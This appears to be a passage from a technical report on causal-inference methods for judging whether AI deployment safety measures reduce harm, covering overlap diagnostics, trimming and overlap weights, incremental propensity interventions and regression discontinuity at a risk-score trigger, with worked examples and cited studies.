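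Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021), in *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, use a decision tree only to explain failures of overlap. They sort cases into 100 bins by estimated propensity score and find the bins that contain only treated or only untreated cases. They flag those where chance is an unlikely explanation for the missing group, after correcting for the number of tests. They then train a tree to identify the cases in the flagged bins. The tree stops splitting a branch when more than 90% of its cases are flagged, or when it holds under 1% of all flagged cases. Each path through the tree becomes a sentence such as "profile age is greater than 1,500 days".

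Wolf and colleagues tested their method on a software company's email campaign. From the group that received emails, they removed everyone whose profile was 1,500 to 1,800 days old and who had received their last email less than 50 days before. The method recovered this segment. The test was fairly easy because the gap had straight edges on two covariates, which suits a tree. They intend the method to detect structural failures, but a significant result shows only that the two groups differ in a bin, not that the chance of treatment there is exactly 0 or 1.

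A propensity model may also give a middling score to a kind of conversation that the log doesn't contain, such as one in a newly supported language. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses two sets of learned rules. The first describes where there are any data, and is learned by separating real cases from artificial ones spread evenly over all possible covariate values. The second describes where, among the real cases, the estimated chance of each treatment is above a minimum. A new case counts as comparable only if it satisfies both sets.

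In the job-training data, Oberst and colleagues treated membership of the randomised trial as the true region of overlap. Their rules identified this region with 88% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies inside and outside the region). The propensity model behind the rules reached 96%, so turning it into readable rules lost some accuracy. An earlier method that searches for a single box of covariate values reached 80%.

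They also compared surgical patients who received high and low doses of opioids. The rules placed 27% of patients in the region of overlap, mainly based on the type of surgery. Two surgeons and a medical student found the rules easy to interpret and mostly as expected, but were puzzled that they set apart heart patients with urinary procedures. One possible explanation was that hospitals bill catheters as urinary surgery, so the code might indicate a more serious heart operation.

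When a measure triggers at a simple threshold, these methods would only recover that threshold. They are more useful when several rules interact, when reviewers use their judgement, or when the operator wants to check whether the system followed the written rule.

### Whether the imbalance matters for harm

A gap or imbalance in the covariates does not necessarily bias the estimate. Suppose that after matching, 60% of treated conversations and 30% of untreated ones come from the newest version of an app, and that the version is unrelated to harm. Suppose also that 12% of treated conversations and 10% of untreated ones come from users with an earlier self-harm flag. Without the measure, harm would follow 2.75% of conversations with flagged users and 0.25% of the rest. The difference in app versions causes no bias, but the smaller difference in flagged users raises the treated group's harm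 rate without the measure by 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05 percentage points. A measure that lowers the harm rate by 0.20 points would therefore appear to lower it by only 0.15.

The analyst can compare the average prognostic score in the matched or weighted groups, which weighs each imbalance by its effect on predicted harm. *Prognostic score-based balance measures can be a useful diagnostic* (Stuart, Lee and Leacy, 2013) used simulated data to test how closely different balance measures tracked bias in the estimated effect. The difference in prognostic scores had the highest correlation with bias overall, and misspecifying the prognostic score model generally made little difference. The average difference across the covariates also tracked bias well.

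The review *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* describes two other measures that Franklin and colleagues found consistently associated with bias. For one, the analyst retrains a treatment model on the matched sample and checks how well it still distinguishes treated from untreated cases. The other is a weighted sum of the differences in all covariates, their squares and their pairwise products. According to the review, it is unclear which covariates to balance when there are very many, and balancing those that affect the outcome only through treatment makes estimators worse. The app version in the example above is such a covariate.

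Checking prognostic balance can show whether a known imbalance matters where untreated traffic exists, but it can't show that untreated traffic is missing. In the main example, the balance would look perfect if a tree-based model scored the high band like the middle band.

### When the covariates include the prompt text

Operators usually log the whole prompt, which probably contains much of what makes a conversation dangerous. An analyst can adjust for the prompt by converting it into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represent its content. Adjusting for all of these numbers makes hidden confounding less likely but overlap harder to satisfy.

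D'Amour and colleagues, in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, prove a limit on how different the treated and untreated groups can be if overlap holds. Suppose half the traffic is treated and every propensity score lies between η and 1 − η. Then, for p covariates:

average difference in means ≤ √(λ × B / p), where B = 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4

Here λ is the smaller of the two groups' covariate variances, each measured in the direction in which that group's covariates vary most. For uncorrelated covariates with a variance of 1, λ is 1. If every score lies between 0.1 and 0.9, B is 7.1, and the average difference can be at most 0.84 standard deviations with 10 covariates, 0.27 with 100 and 0.08 with 1,000. If the groups keep differing by a similar amount on each new covariate, overlap must eventually fail.

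The reason is that small differences add up. Suppose the covariates are independent and normally distributed, and each differs between the groups by 0.2 standard deviations, which would be hard to see in a histogram. The best classifier could then tell treated from untreated cases with 62% accuracy from 10 covariates, 84% from 100 and 99.9% from 1,000. D'Amour and colleagues show that accuracy cannot exceed 1 − η if all propensity scores lie between η and 1 − η, so with 1,000 covariates some scores must lie within about 0.1 percentage points of 0 or 1. They also show that if a classifier reaches 99% accuracy, at most 10% of cases can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

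Correlated covariates can loosen the limit. If a few topics account for most of the variation in an embedding, λ grows with the number of covariates and larger differences are possible. Overlap can also hold if treatment depends on only a few covariates, because the others then add nothing to the prediction. Random assignment is the safest case, because in the middle band, where chance decides who receives the measure, the propensity score stays at 0.5 however much text the analyst includes.

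A trigger classifier that reads the prompt causes a more direct failure of overlap. The text determines the risk score, which determines the treatment, so the propensity score given the full text is 0 or 1.

Text can also reintroduce a variable that the analyst left out of the covariates. In the example of a measure launched in one region, the analyst left out region to make the two regions comparable. But place names, spelling and language in the prompts can reveal the region, so a model that reads them may again predict treatment almost perfectly.

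### Removing what only reveals the treatment

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study treatments that are part of a text, such as the politeness of an email, which may affect how soon a reply comes. Anyone who reads the email knows whether it is polite, so the propensity score given the full text is 0 or 1. They call this overlap failure apparent because some of the wording may reveal the treatment without being a confounder, and discarding that wording may restore overlap.

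Their remedy first uses a language model to predict each text's outcome with the treatment, Q₁(X), and without it, Q₀(X). Q₀ is a prognostic score. The model also learns to predict the treatment, which makes it less likely to discard confounders, but the method doesn't use that prediction. The predictions for each text come from a model trained on other texts.

The second stage sets the text aside and estimates a new propensity score, g, from the two predicted outcomes alone. Wording that affects neither prediction can no longer push this score towards 0 or 1. Gui and Veitch then combine g and Q₀ in a doubly robust estimate:

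effect ≈ average of (Y − Q₀) over treated texts − weighted average of (Y − Q₀) over untreated texts, with weights g/(1 − g)

This estimates the effect of changing the treatment in the treated texts while keeping the rest the same. It relies on three conditions: the text contains all common causes of the treatment and the outcome, readers perceive the treatment as the writer intended it, and the parts of the text that matter for confounding do not determine the treatment. If these hold, the outcome model's error only has to shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size. Confidence intervals based on the outcome model alone would require it to shrink faster than one over the square root.

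Gui and Veitch tested the two-stage method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The treatment was a five-star review rather than a one- or two-star review, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. They simulated outcomes with a true effect of 1 or 0 in eight settings that varied in noise and strength of confounding. The outcome model alone had an average bias of 0.08 to 0.56, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect in at most 2% of runs. The two-stage method had an average bias of 0.002 to 0.11, and its intervals contained the true effect in 57% to 87% of runs.

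The two-stage method was better in seven settings and slightly more biased in the eighth, which had little noise, weak confounding and no true effect. Its intervals were still too narrow, probably because the language model's predictions were not accurate enough. The confounder in this test was a single yes-or-no fact, and the true propensity scores for its two values were 0.6 and 0.8, so the method had good overlap to recover.

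In a second application, they estimated how politeness in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator affected the chance of a response within 15 days. The raw comparison suggested that politeness lowered the chance by 4 percentage points. The two-stage method estimated that it raised the chance by 20 points, with an interval from 17 to 23. The outcome model alone gave nearly the same estimate, but with an interval about a seventh as wide. The true effect is unknown, but given the simulation results, even the wider interval is probably too narrow.

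### When dropping a feature is safe

An operator can safely drop a feature that predicts treatment if the feature affects harm only through the measure and isn't a sign of an unrecorded cause of harm. A random rollout number meets this condition. A prompt's language may not, because users who write in different languages may differ in their access to help in a crisis.

Overlap diagnostics cannot show whether dropping a feature was safe. When an analyst drops a feature, each new propensity score is an average of the scores it replaces, so the most extreme scores either move towards the middle or stay the same. Histograms and O-values therefore tend to improve whether the feature was harmless or the main confounder.

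The operator can check whether a feature predicts harm among untreated conversations that are otherwise alike, but this check is weak because harm is rare. The middle band has 150 harms among its untreated conversations. If half of those conversations have a feature unrelated to harm, about 75 harms should occur in each half. A split of 87 to 63 would not be statistically significant, so a feature that raised the risk by more than a third could easily go undetected.

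The two-stage method cannot fix the lack of overlap in the main example's high band, because the same text triggers the measure and signals danger, but it may expose the problem. A comparison on Q₀ alone can seem to have overlap if the model extrapolates badly. But the log contains treated outcomes in both the middle and high bands, so an accurate model would give them different values of Q₁, 2.00% and 0.30%. No untreated conversation has the high band's pair of predictions, and an accurate estimate of g there would be 1.

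## Measuring the effect only where comparisons exist

Once an operator knows which traffic lacks a comparison, it can keep its log and narrow its question to the effect on the rest. Analysts have several ways to do this, and all of them estimate a weighted average. Write τ(X) for the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) among conversations of kind X, and g(X) for the importance the analyst gives to that kind. Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, use this general form:

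weighted effect = E[ g(X) × τ(X) ] / E[ g(X) ]

The analyst estimates the effect by giving each treated conversation a weight of g/e and each untreated one a weight of g/(1 − e), where e is the propensity score, and then comparing the weighted harm rates. Setting g to 1 gives the average effect, and setting it to e gives the effect on the treated. Both choices require dividing by zero in the high band of the invented example. Setting g to zero wherever e is 0 or 1 avoids this.

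### Trimming

Trimming sets g to 1 for propensity scores between α and 1 − α and to 0 outside that range. Analysts used to choose the cutoff α by habit. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, instead looked for the cutoff that gives the most precise estimate. If the outcome has the same variance σ² everywhere, then:

variance = σ² × (sum of k over the conversations kept) / (number kept)², where k = 1/(e(1 − e))

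Suppose the analyst has kept n conversations and considers adding one more. The sum rises by that conversation's k, while the squared number rises by a share of about 2/n. The variance therefore falls only if the new k is less than twice the average k so far. The best cutoff satisfies:

1/(α(1 − α)) = 2 × average k among conversations with scores between α and 1 − α

This cutoff differs from log to log, but the simpler rule of keeping only records with scores from 0.1 to 0.9 does nearly as well. It gave a variance within 4% of the minimum for every distribution of scores that Crump and colleagues tried.

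They also applied the method to the job-training data. The best cutoff was 0.066, which removed 2,363 of the 2,675 people and left 183 controls and 129 trainees. They calculated that this reduced the variance by a factor of 160,000, because most of the controls were nothing like the trainees. The estimated effect on earnings was negative, although the randomised trial had found a gain of $1,794. The estimate had a large standard error, and it covered a different group of people from the trial because trimming had removed 56 of the 185 trainees.

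The rule assumes equal outcome variances, which Crump and colleagues defend by arguing that variances rarely differ by a factor of ten. They easily can when harms are rare, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is then nearly proportional to its rate. For example, conversations with a 5% chance of treatment and a harm rate of 0.01% with or without it would each add about an eighth as much variance as a middle-band conversation, yet the 0.1 rule discards them. The assumption does still let an analyst set the cutoff without looking at outcomes, which prevents them from picking the sample that gives a flattering result.

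### Overlap, matching and entropy weights

Trimming keeps a conversation with a score of 0.89 and drops one with 0.91, whereas overlap weights reduce the influence of extreme scores gradually. Each conversation's weight is its probability of the treatment it did not receive, so treated conversations get 1 − e and untreated ones get e. This corresponds to g = e(1 − e), which Crump and colleagues showed gives the smallest variance of any g when outcome variances are equal. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* that if the analyst estimates the scores by logistic regression, the two weighted groups also have exactly the same mean on every covariate in the model.

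Matching weights set g to the smaller of e and 1 − e. Where the rule treats four in five conversations, each untreated conversation gets a weight of 1 and each treated one a weight of 1/4, much like pairing each untreated conversation with one treated conversation. Entropy weights set g to −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e), which measures how unpredictable the treatment is.

These methods can disagree even with unlimited data. Suppose that in another invented log, half the conversations have a 50% chance of treatment and an effect of −0.20 percentage points, while the other half have an 80% chance and an effect of −1.00 points:

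| Method | g at e = 0.5 | g at e = 0.8 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming at 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 | 1 | −0.60 |
| Entropy weights | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.54 |
| Overlap weights | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| Matching weights | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.43 |

The average effect in this log is −0.60 points, and the effect on the treated is −0.69. Overlap, matching and entropy weights all rank the conversations in the same order but weight them differently, so their estimates differ whenever the effect varies across conversations. Matsouaka and Zhou argue that all three describe the same population, the cases for which either treatment is plausible, but this is only loosely true.

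In practice, ordinary weighting and overlap weighting can give similar estimates. *Marginal Interventional Effects* (Zhou and Opacic, 2022) used the right heart catheterisation data to estimate how the procedure changed survival after 180 days. The average effect was −5.4 percentage points with ordinary weighting (standard error 1.7), and the overlap-weighted effect was −5.9 points (standard error 1.35). With machine learning models of both treatment and outcome, the estimates were −4.6 and −5.2 points respectively, and the overlap estimate was slightly less precise.

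### What the main example gives

In the main invented log, every high-band conversation is treated and gets an overlap weight of 1 − 1 = 0. Every low-band conversation is untreated and also gets a weight of 0. Only the middle band remains. All its conversations have the same propensity score, so trimming and all three kinds of weights give the same answer:

effect = 90/30,000 − 150/30,000 = −0.20 percentage points

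The measure prevented about 60 harms among the band's 30,000 treated conversations (95% interval roughly 30 to 90). The band makes up 6% of the traffic and about 10% of the harm recorded in treated traffic (90 of 890 cases).

If random time-outs had left 40 high-band conversations untreated, overlap weighting would give that band only 0.3% of the total weight. The estimate's standard error would be about 0.05 points, compared with 1.08 for the average effect over the two bands. But the estimate would still be about −0.20 even if the measure lowered the high band's harm rate by one point.

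An operator could easily misreport this result by multiplying 0.20 points by all 70,000 treated conversations, which gives 140 harms prevented. The true figure is 460 if q, the high band's harm rate without the measure, is 3%. Wan (2024) made the same mistake when comparing overlap weights with another method on records of 42,628 Texas Medicaid patients with diabetes. Wan noted that the weights describe the overlap population, but presented the result as an effect in the total population.

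Wan's simulations also show that overlap weights can't make up for a shortage of events. The estimates were unstable when 2.5% of 4,000 people were treated and the risk of the outcome was 1%, which implies about one event in the treated group.

### Multiplying the odds of treatment

Another approach leaves everyone in the analysis and considers a smaller change than treating all conversations or none. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, imagines multiplying everyone's odds of treatment by a constant δ. A propensity score of e then becomes:

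new score = δe / (δe + 1 − e)

If δ is 1.5, a 5% chance of treatment becomes 7.3%, a 25% chance becomes 33%, and a 50% chance becomes 60%. A chance of 0 stays at 0 and a chance of 1 stays at 1. Write μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) for the harm rates with and without the measure among conversations of kind X. The overall harm rate after the change is:

E[ (δe × μ₁ + (1 − e) × μ₀) / (δe + 1 − e) ]

The formula reduces to μ₁ where e is 1 and to μ₀ where e is 0. The log contains both rates, so the calculation doesn't use the missing rate q. The method still requires consistency and no hidden confounding, but it doesn't require overlap.

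In the main example, only the middle band responds to the change:

| Multiplier δ | Middle band treated | Total harms |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0% | 1,190 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1,150 |
| 1 (as logged) | 50% | 1,130 |
| 2 | 67% | 1,110 |
| Very large | 100% | 1,070 |

The top row does not describe switching the measure off, because the high band still receives it.

Zhou and Opacic connect these interventions to overlap weights. They divide the change in harm by the change in the number of conversations treated. As δ approaches 1, this ratio approaches the overlap-weighted effect, because a very small increase in the odds raises each score in proportion to e(1 − e). The overlap-weighted effect is therefore the effect per additional treated conversation when the odds rise slightly for every conversation. If every score is below 1, adding the same small amount to each one instead gives the average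 effect, and raising each by the same small percentage gives the effect on the treated.

Bonvini, McClean and colleagues note in *Incremental causal effects* (2021) that overlap is more likely to fail when people can receive a treatment repeatedly, which makes incremental interventions particularly useful in these cases. An operator that analyses accounts has this problem, because an account with ten conversations can receive the measure in 1,024 different patterns. Kennedy calculates that even if a coin toss decided each treatment, a study would need nearly 12,000 people to have a 99% chance of seeing every pattern. The incremental approach replaces these patterns with a single curve showing how harm changes with δ.

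### A slightly stricter or looser trigger

Changing the odds resembles a real policy change when human judgement decides who receives the measure. Kennedy gives the example of judges becoming slightly more lenient. An operator might tell its reviewers to restrict accounts a little more readily, which would mostly affect borderline accounts. The match is imperfect because δ is the same for everyone, while new guidance could change decisions about fraud more than decisions about self-harm. The calculation also assumes that the change affects harm only by changing who receives the measure. That assumption fails if users hear about the stricter reviews and start wording their requests more carefully.

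With a fixed threshold, the method cannot estimate the effect of a stricter or looser trigger. Every propensity score is 0 or 1, so no value of δ changes who receives the measure, and the curve is flat at the harm rate already in the log. Overlap weights are zero for every conversation, so the weighted estimate is zero divided by zero. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 would apply the measure to conversations that score between those values, but the log has no treated conversations with those scores. The nearest evidence comes from comparing conversations just above and just below the threshold.

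This problem may not show up in the software's output, because a propensity model that leaves out the risk score will still produce positive weights and an effect estimate. An operator that knows its trigger rule should calculate the weights from that rule.

### The dispute over changing the question

Susmann and colleagues object that these methods no longer estimate the average effect, which was the original question, and that the overlap population can be hard to interpret when there are many covariates. They prefer to report bounds on the average effect that allow for the missing traffic. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) add that changing the question can weaken research meant to influence policy, because the estimate may not represent the population policymakers care about.

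*Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this practice as settling for a nearby parameter instead of the intended one. It also tests trimming when analysts still claim to estimate the original effect. The simulations used 10,000 cases, a correct propensity model and a wrong outcome model. Without trimming, the doubly robust estimator's 95% intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time. This coverage fell to 71% with a cutoff of 0.05 and to 34% with a cutoff of 0.10, because trimming removed the cases whose errors would have corrected the outcome model. The paper restores coverage to about 95% by fitting a curve to the remaining cases and using it to estimate what the trimmed cases would have contributed. This requires cases with propensity scores approaching the extreme. The main example has none between 0.5 and 1, so the correction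 could not recover the high band's contribution.

Defenders reply that the overlap population is often the one that matters. Lu and colleagues describe it as the patients "on the fence" between two treatments, for whom evidence is most useful. Matsouaka and Zhou argue that some people should be excluded from the question. For example, the effect of breastfeeding is irrelevant for infants whose mothers cannot breastfeed. Crump and colleagues recommend reporting the effect in the trimmed population alongside the imprecise estimate for everyone, but they don't claim that the trimmed population is interesting in itself. They also suggest that its effect can show whether a treatment helps or harms at least some group.

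The medical argument transfers poorly to deployment logs. Doctors who always give a drug to certain patients often have good evidence that it works for those patients, but an operator may apply a safety measure to all high-risk conversations as a precaution, without knowing whether it helps. A propensity score of 0.5 may also reflect an unfinished rollout or an old version of the app that left half the conversations of some kind untreated, rather than an operator's indecision.

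The overlap population also depends on the trigger rule. If an operator changes its rule between two years, the overlap-weighted effect can change even if the measure works as well as before on every kind of conversation. The criticism that the population is hard to describe is weaker when the trigger uses a single score, because the population is then "conversations in the middle risk band." A population defined by reviewers' decisions on dozens of covariates may have no short description.

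Which side is right depends on the operator's decision. An operator deciding whether to treat the whole middle band needs the estimate of −0.20 points. Treating the other 30,000 conversations would prevent about 60 more harms, or one for every 500 extra uses of the measure. Dropping the measure from the middle band alone would add about the same number. The operator could weigh either figure against the disruption the measure causes in harmless conversations.

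The estimated effect may not apply if the trigger is tightened to cover part of the low band, because the measure may work differently there. The effect of loosening the trigger in the high band depends on q, which these methods do not estimate.

The effect of removing the measure altogether also depends on q. Harms would rise by 460 if q is 3% but fall by 140 if q is 1.5%. An operator that relied on the overlap estimate alone would keep the measure in both cases, even though it increases total harms in the second.

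## Comparing traffic just above and just below the trigger

Overlap weights can't be used with a strict threshold, because no score has both treated and untreated conversations. But if the threshold is 0.80, a conversation that scores 0.801 is probably about as dangerous as one that scores 0.799, and only the first receives the measure. Regression discontinuity compares harm just above the threshold with harm just below it and attributes any sudden jump to the measure.

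### The jump at the threshold

Write S for the risk score and c for the threshold. In a sharp design, every conversation at or above c receives the measure and no other conversation does. The estimate is then:

effect at the threshold = limit of E[Y | S=s] as s falls to c − limit of E[Y | S=s] as s rises to c

Just above the threshold everyone is treated, so the harm rate at score s is E[Y(1) | S=s]. If that rate changes smoothly with the score, it approaches E[Y(1) | S=c] as s falls to c. Just below the threshold no one is treated, so under the same assumption the harm rate approaches E[Y(0) | S=c] as s rises to c. The difference between these two limits is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) at the threshold. This method relies on smoothness where other methods rely on overlap. It fails if something else changes at c. For example, if a score of 0.80 also sends the conversation to a human reviewer,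 the difference combines the effects of the safety measure and the review.

Suppose the high band in the main example starts at 0.80, and harm follows 1.00% of conversations with that score without the measure and 0.60% with it. Under a strict threshold, the harm rate would drop by 0.40 percentage points at 0.80. In the main example, however, half the middle band also receives the measure, so the rate just below 0.80 is 0.80% and the visible drop is only 0.20 points. A fuzzy design corrects for this by dividing the jump in harm by the jump in the share treated:

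effect at the threshold = (0.60% − 0.80%) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.40 percentage points

This is the effect on conversations that receive the measure only if their score crosses the threshold. Besides smoothness, *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) lists two assumptions for the fuzzy design. Crossing the threshold must affect harm only through the measure, and it must never cause a conversation to lose the measure.

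In the main example, the operator could compare treated and untreated conversations just below 0.80, because treatment there is random. The fuzzy design is more useful when treatment depends on reviewers' decisions or user reports, since those may depend on things the log doesn't record.

### Choosing the bandwidth

Few conversations score almost exactly 0.80, so the analyst has to include some further away. The distance allowed on each side is the bandwidth, h. A wider bandwidth provides more data but includes conversations that differ more in risk.

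Comparing plain averages can give a wrong estimate even within a narrow range. If h is 0.02, the conversations above the threshold score about 0.02 higher on average than those below it. If harm rises by 0.10 points over that distance, the comparison shows only half of the 0.20-point drop. Analysts therefore usually fit a separate straight line on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold. Many also weight each conversation by 1 − |s − c|/h, so one that scores 0.79 counts half as much as one at the threshold. They often choose the h that minimises the expected squared error.

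The lines can still mislead if the true harm rate curves. Dong and Kolesár (2021), in *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?*, recommend setting a limit on how sharply the rate can bend, calculating the largest bias a curve within that limit could cause, and widening the confidence interval to allow for it. If the limit is right, the interval is valid at any bandwidth. In general, the analyst cannot learn the right limit from the data and has to defend it on other grounds.

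This comparison is imprecise when harms are rare. Suppose 4,000 conversations lie within 0.02 of the threshold, 2,000 on each side, with about 32 harms below it and 24 above. Even if harm rates barely changed over that range, so that the operator could compare averages, the estimated effect would be −0.40 percentage points with a standard error of 0.37. Fitting sloped lines instead would roughly double the standard error, and the operator would then need about 14 times as many conversations to reduce it to 0.2 points.

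Rounding in the logged score can also cause problems. Dong and Kolesár found that 23% of the regression discontinuity papers they surveyed in leading economics journals used a score measured with error, most often because of rounding or grouping. Suppose the trigger fires when the exact score reaches 0.80, but the log keeps only two decimals. If the log rounds down, every row marked 0.80 crossed the threshold, and the usual analysis estimates the average effect for scores between 0.80 and 0.81. If the log rounds to the nearest hundredth, rows marked 0.80 include scores as low as 0.795, which did not cross the threshold, so the analyst should drop those rows.

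### Users who reword until they pass

The comparison also fails if people can choose which side of the threshold they land on. The standard check, which McCrary proposed in 2008, is to look for a jump in the number of cases at the threshold. If users reword flagged prompts to make them slightly milder, an unusually large number of conversations will score just below the threshold.

This check can miss enough rewording to distort the result. Suppose a strict threshold has 4,000 conversations on each side, with 40 harms below and 24 above. Then 160 users who received the measure reword their prompts, the new prompts score just below the threshold, and 8 of these second attempts lead to harm. The first attempts stay in the log, so the counts are 4,000 above and 4,160 below, which is not a statistically significant difference. But the harm rate below the threshold rises from 1.00% to 1.15%, and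 the estimated effect grows from −0.40 to −0.55 percentage points, because the harms displaced below the threshold again make the measure look more effective.

A borderline result is also hard to interpret. *Regression Discontinuity Designs Under Interference* (2024) reports a p-value of 0.066 for the Mexican welfare programme PROGRESA and does not treat it as strong evidence of a jump. An operator that links attempts by user can avoid the problem by using only each user's first score.

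### Facebook's automated moderation

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) applied the fuzzy design to 412 million public Facebook comments and posts that US adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment, so people saw it only if they chose to view all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the author. The design was fuzzy because Facebook could remove lower-scoring comments after user reports, and other systems could exempt higher-scoring ones.

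In each thread, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 5 percentage points of a threshold. They then counted later comments and later interventions, meaning comments that Facebook went on to hide or delete. They did the same for each user over periods of 7 to 28 days. The table shows the estimated effects of deletion, with 95% intervals:

| Group | Later comments | Later interventions |
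|---|---|---|
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| The same, without the deleted comment's author | −7.4 (−13.4 to −1.4) | −0.88 (−1.53 to −0.22) |
| Threads with more than 20 earlier comments | +43 (−83 to +169) | +2.3 (−3.0 to +7.6) |
| First-time offenders, 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| First-time offenders, 28 days | −2.0 (−10.1 to +6.1) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |
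| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −9.8 (−42.0 to +22.3) | −0.28 (−0.48 to −0.07) |

Short threads whose comment scored just below the deletion threshold went on to receive an average of 27.7 comments and 1.5 interventions. Relative to these averages, deletion cut later comments by nearly half and interventions by almost two thirds. Much of the fall in rule-breaking may reflect shorter threads, but the results for first-time offenders suggest that thread length isn't the whole explanation. The estimated drop in their commenting shrank over four weeks, while the drop in interventions persisted.

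In long threads, deletion had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that participants are less likely to notice any one comment among many. But there were only about a quarter as many long threads as short ones, and the intervals for long threads are wide enough to include the effects estimated in short ones, so the study doesn't show that deletion works less well in long threads.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on any outcome. The estimates were fairly precise. In short threads, for example, the interval for the effect on later interventions was −0.10 to +0.14.

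The design passed the usual checks. The number of comments did not jump at either threshold, and the researchers thought it implausible that users could steer their scores. They also repeated the analysis on activity from before the scored comment, which deletion could not have changed, and found no significant effects. Small changes in bandwidth made little difference to the estimates.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues stress that they measured effects only at the thresholds Facebook used, so hiding might work better at a different one. Facebook had usually hidden the comments just below the deletion threshold, so the deletion estimates compare deletion with hiding rather than with no action. Repeat offenders also lost the right to post for a day, so the results for them combine the effects of two penalties. The outcome measure counts only cases in which Facebook acted, so a user who learned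 to word threats in ways that escaped moderation would appear to have improved.

Two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, support the result for hiding. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports both trials, each with 100,000 users. In the second, Nextdoor hid content with a toxicity score of 0.70 or more from half of the users. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but hiding had no significant effect on 13 other measures, including how much offensive content people wrote. This trial covered all content above the threshold, not just content near it. However, it tested the effect of hiding on people who would have seen the content, whereas the Facebook study also followed the people who wrote it.

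### Noise in the score as a lottery

Regression discontinuity assumes that harm changes smoothly with the score. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues, 2020) instead relies on random error in the score. It treats each case's recorded score S as a noisy measurement of an underlying level U. Two conversations with the same U can then land on opposite sides of the threshold by chance, so overlap can hold for U even though it fails for S.

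If the noise followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, a conversation with an underlying score of 0.79 would have a 31% chance of reaching the 0.80 threshold. At an underlying score of 0.76, the chance would be about 2%.

The analyst can't match conversations on U because the log contains only S. Eckles and colleagues therefore choose weights γ₊(S) for treated cases and γ₋(S) for untreated ones, so that at every underlying level u:

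E[γ₊(S) | U=u] ≈ E[γ₋(S) | U=u]

Each γ is zero on the other side of the threshold. When the two sides of the formula match, the weighted groups have the same mix of underlying levels. To calculate the averages, the analyst has to know how the noise is distributed, but not how U is distributed or how harm depends on it. The noise must also be unrelated to the potential outcomes among cases with the same U.

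Eckles and colleagues tested the method on 11,306 South African patients with HIV. Guidelines then called for immediate drug treatment if a blood test counted fewer than 350 CD4 immune cells per microlitre. They estimated the test's noise from a separate group of 553 people whose blood was tested twice. Using only that noise and the fact that the outcome was yes or no, they estimated that immediate treatment raised the share of patients still in care after a year by 11 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 21. Fitting a straight line on each side of the threshold gave 16 points, with an interval from 8 to 25.

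They also show that understating the noise makes the intervals less precise but still valid. Overstating it is riskier, because the analyst would treat conversations as interchangeable when they were not.

An operator can measure the noise by rescoring a prompt several times only if the deployed classifier was itself random. Many classifiers give the same text the same score every time, so chance in the scoring played no part in which prompts received the measure. Rescoring those prompts with a randomised version would produce varied scores, but the original score would still have decided which prompts were treated.

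If the trigger was a language model that sampled its verdict at random, the operator could use rescoring to estimate each prompt's propensity score as well as the noise distribution. If 30 of 100 new scores for a logged prompt reach the threshold, the prompt's propensity score is about 0.30, and the operator can use ordinary weighting. The operator must rescore with the same classifier version, settings and conversation history as in the original decision. The original random draw must also have affected harm only by determining whether the conversation received the measure.

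Kireyev used similar randomness in chatbots' own replies. In the WildChat data, at least 99.6% of conversations with each model used the same default randomness setting, so chance could decide whether the model refused a prompt. In the other dataset, users could change the setting and the log did not record their choice, so refusals might have depended on the user. Kireyev had to compare similar prompts, but an operator that can rerun its own trigger can directly estimate the chance that it fires on each prompt.

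### Triggers with many inputs

A trigger may combine several scores. For example, an operator might apply a measure if a self-harm score reaches 0.80 or a violence score reaches 0.90. The threshold is a boundary in two dimensions. *Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Titiunik and Yu, 2025) reviews over 80 studies that used such boundaries. Researchers often reduce the problem to one dimension by measuring each case's distance from the boundary. This can hide differences in the effect, because a measure may help people just over the self-harm line but not those just over the violence line.

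Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, offer a method that also works for more complicated rules. If A(x) is the probability that the rule treats a case with inputs x, their approximate propensity score is:

p(x) = average of A over a small ball around x, as the ball shrinks to nothing

In the main example, p is 0 in the low band, 0.5 in the middle band and 1 in the high band. It is 0.25 at the edge between the low and middle bands and 0.75 at the edge between the middle and high bands. Narita and Yata prove that, if average outcomes change smoothly near such edges, the data identify the effect of the rule's decision where p is strictly between 0 and 1. In the example, this covers both the random assignment in the middle band and the natural experiments at its edges. Narita and Yata also prove that the data cannot identify the average effect in a region where p is 0 or 1.

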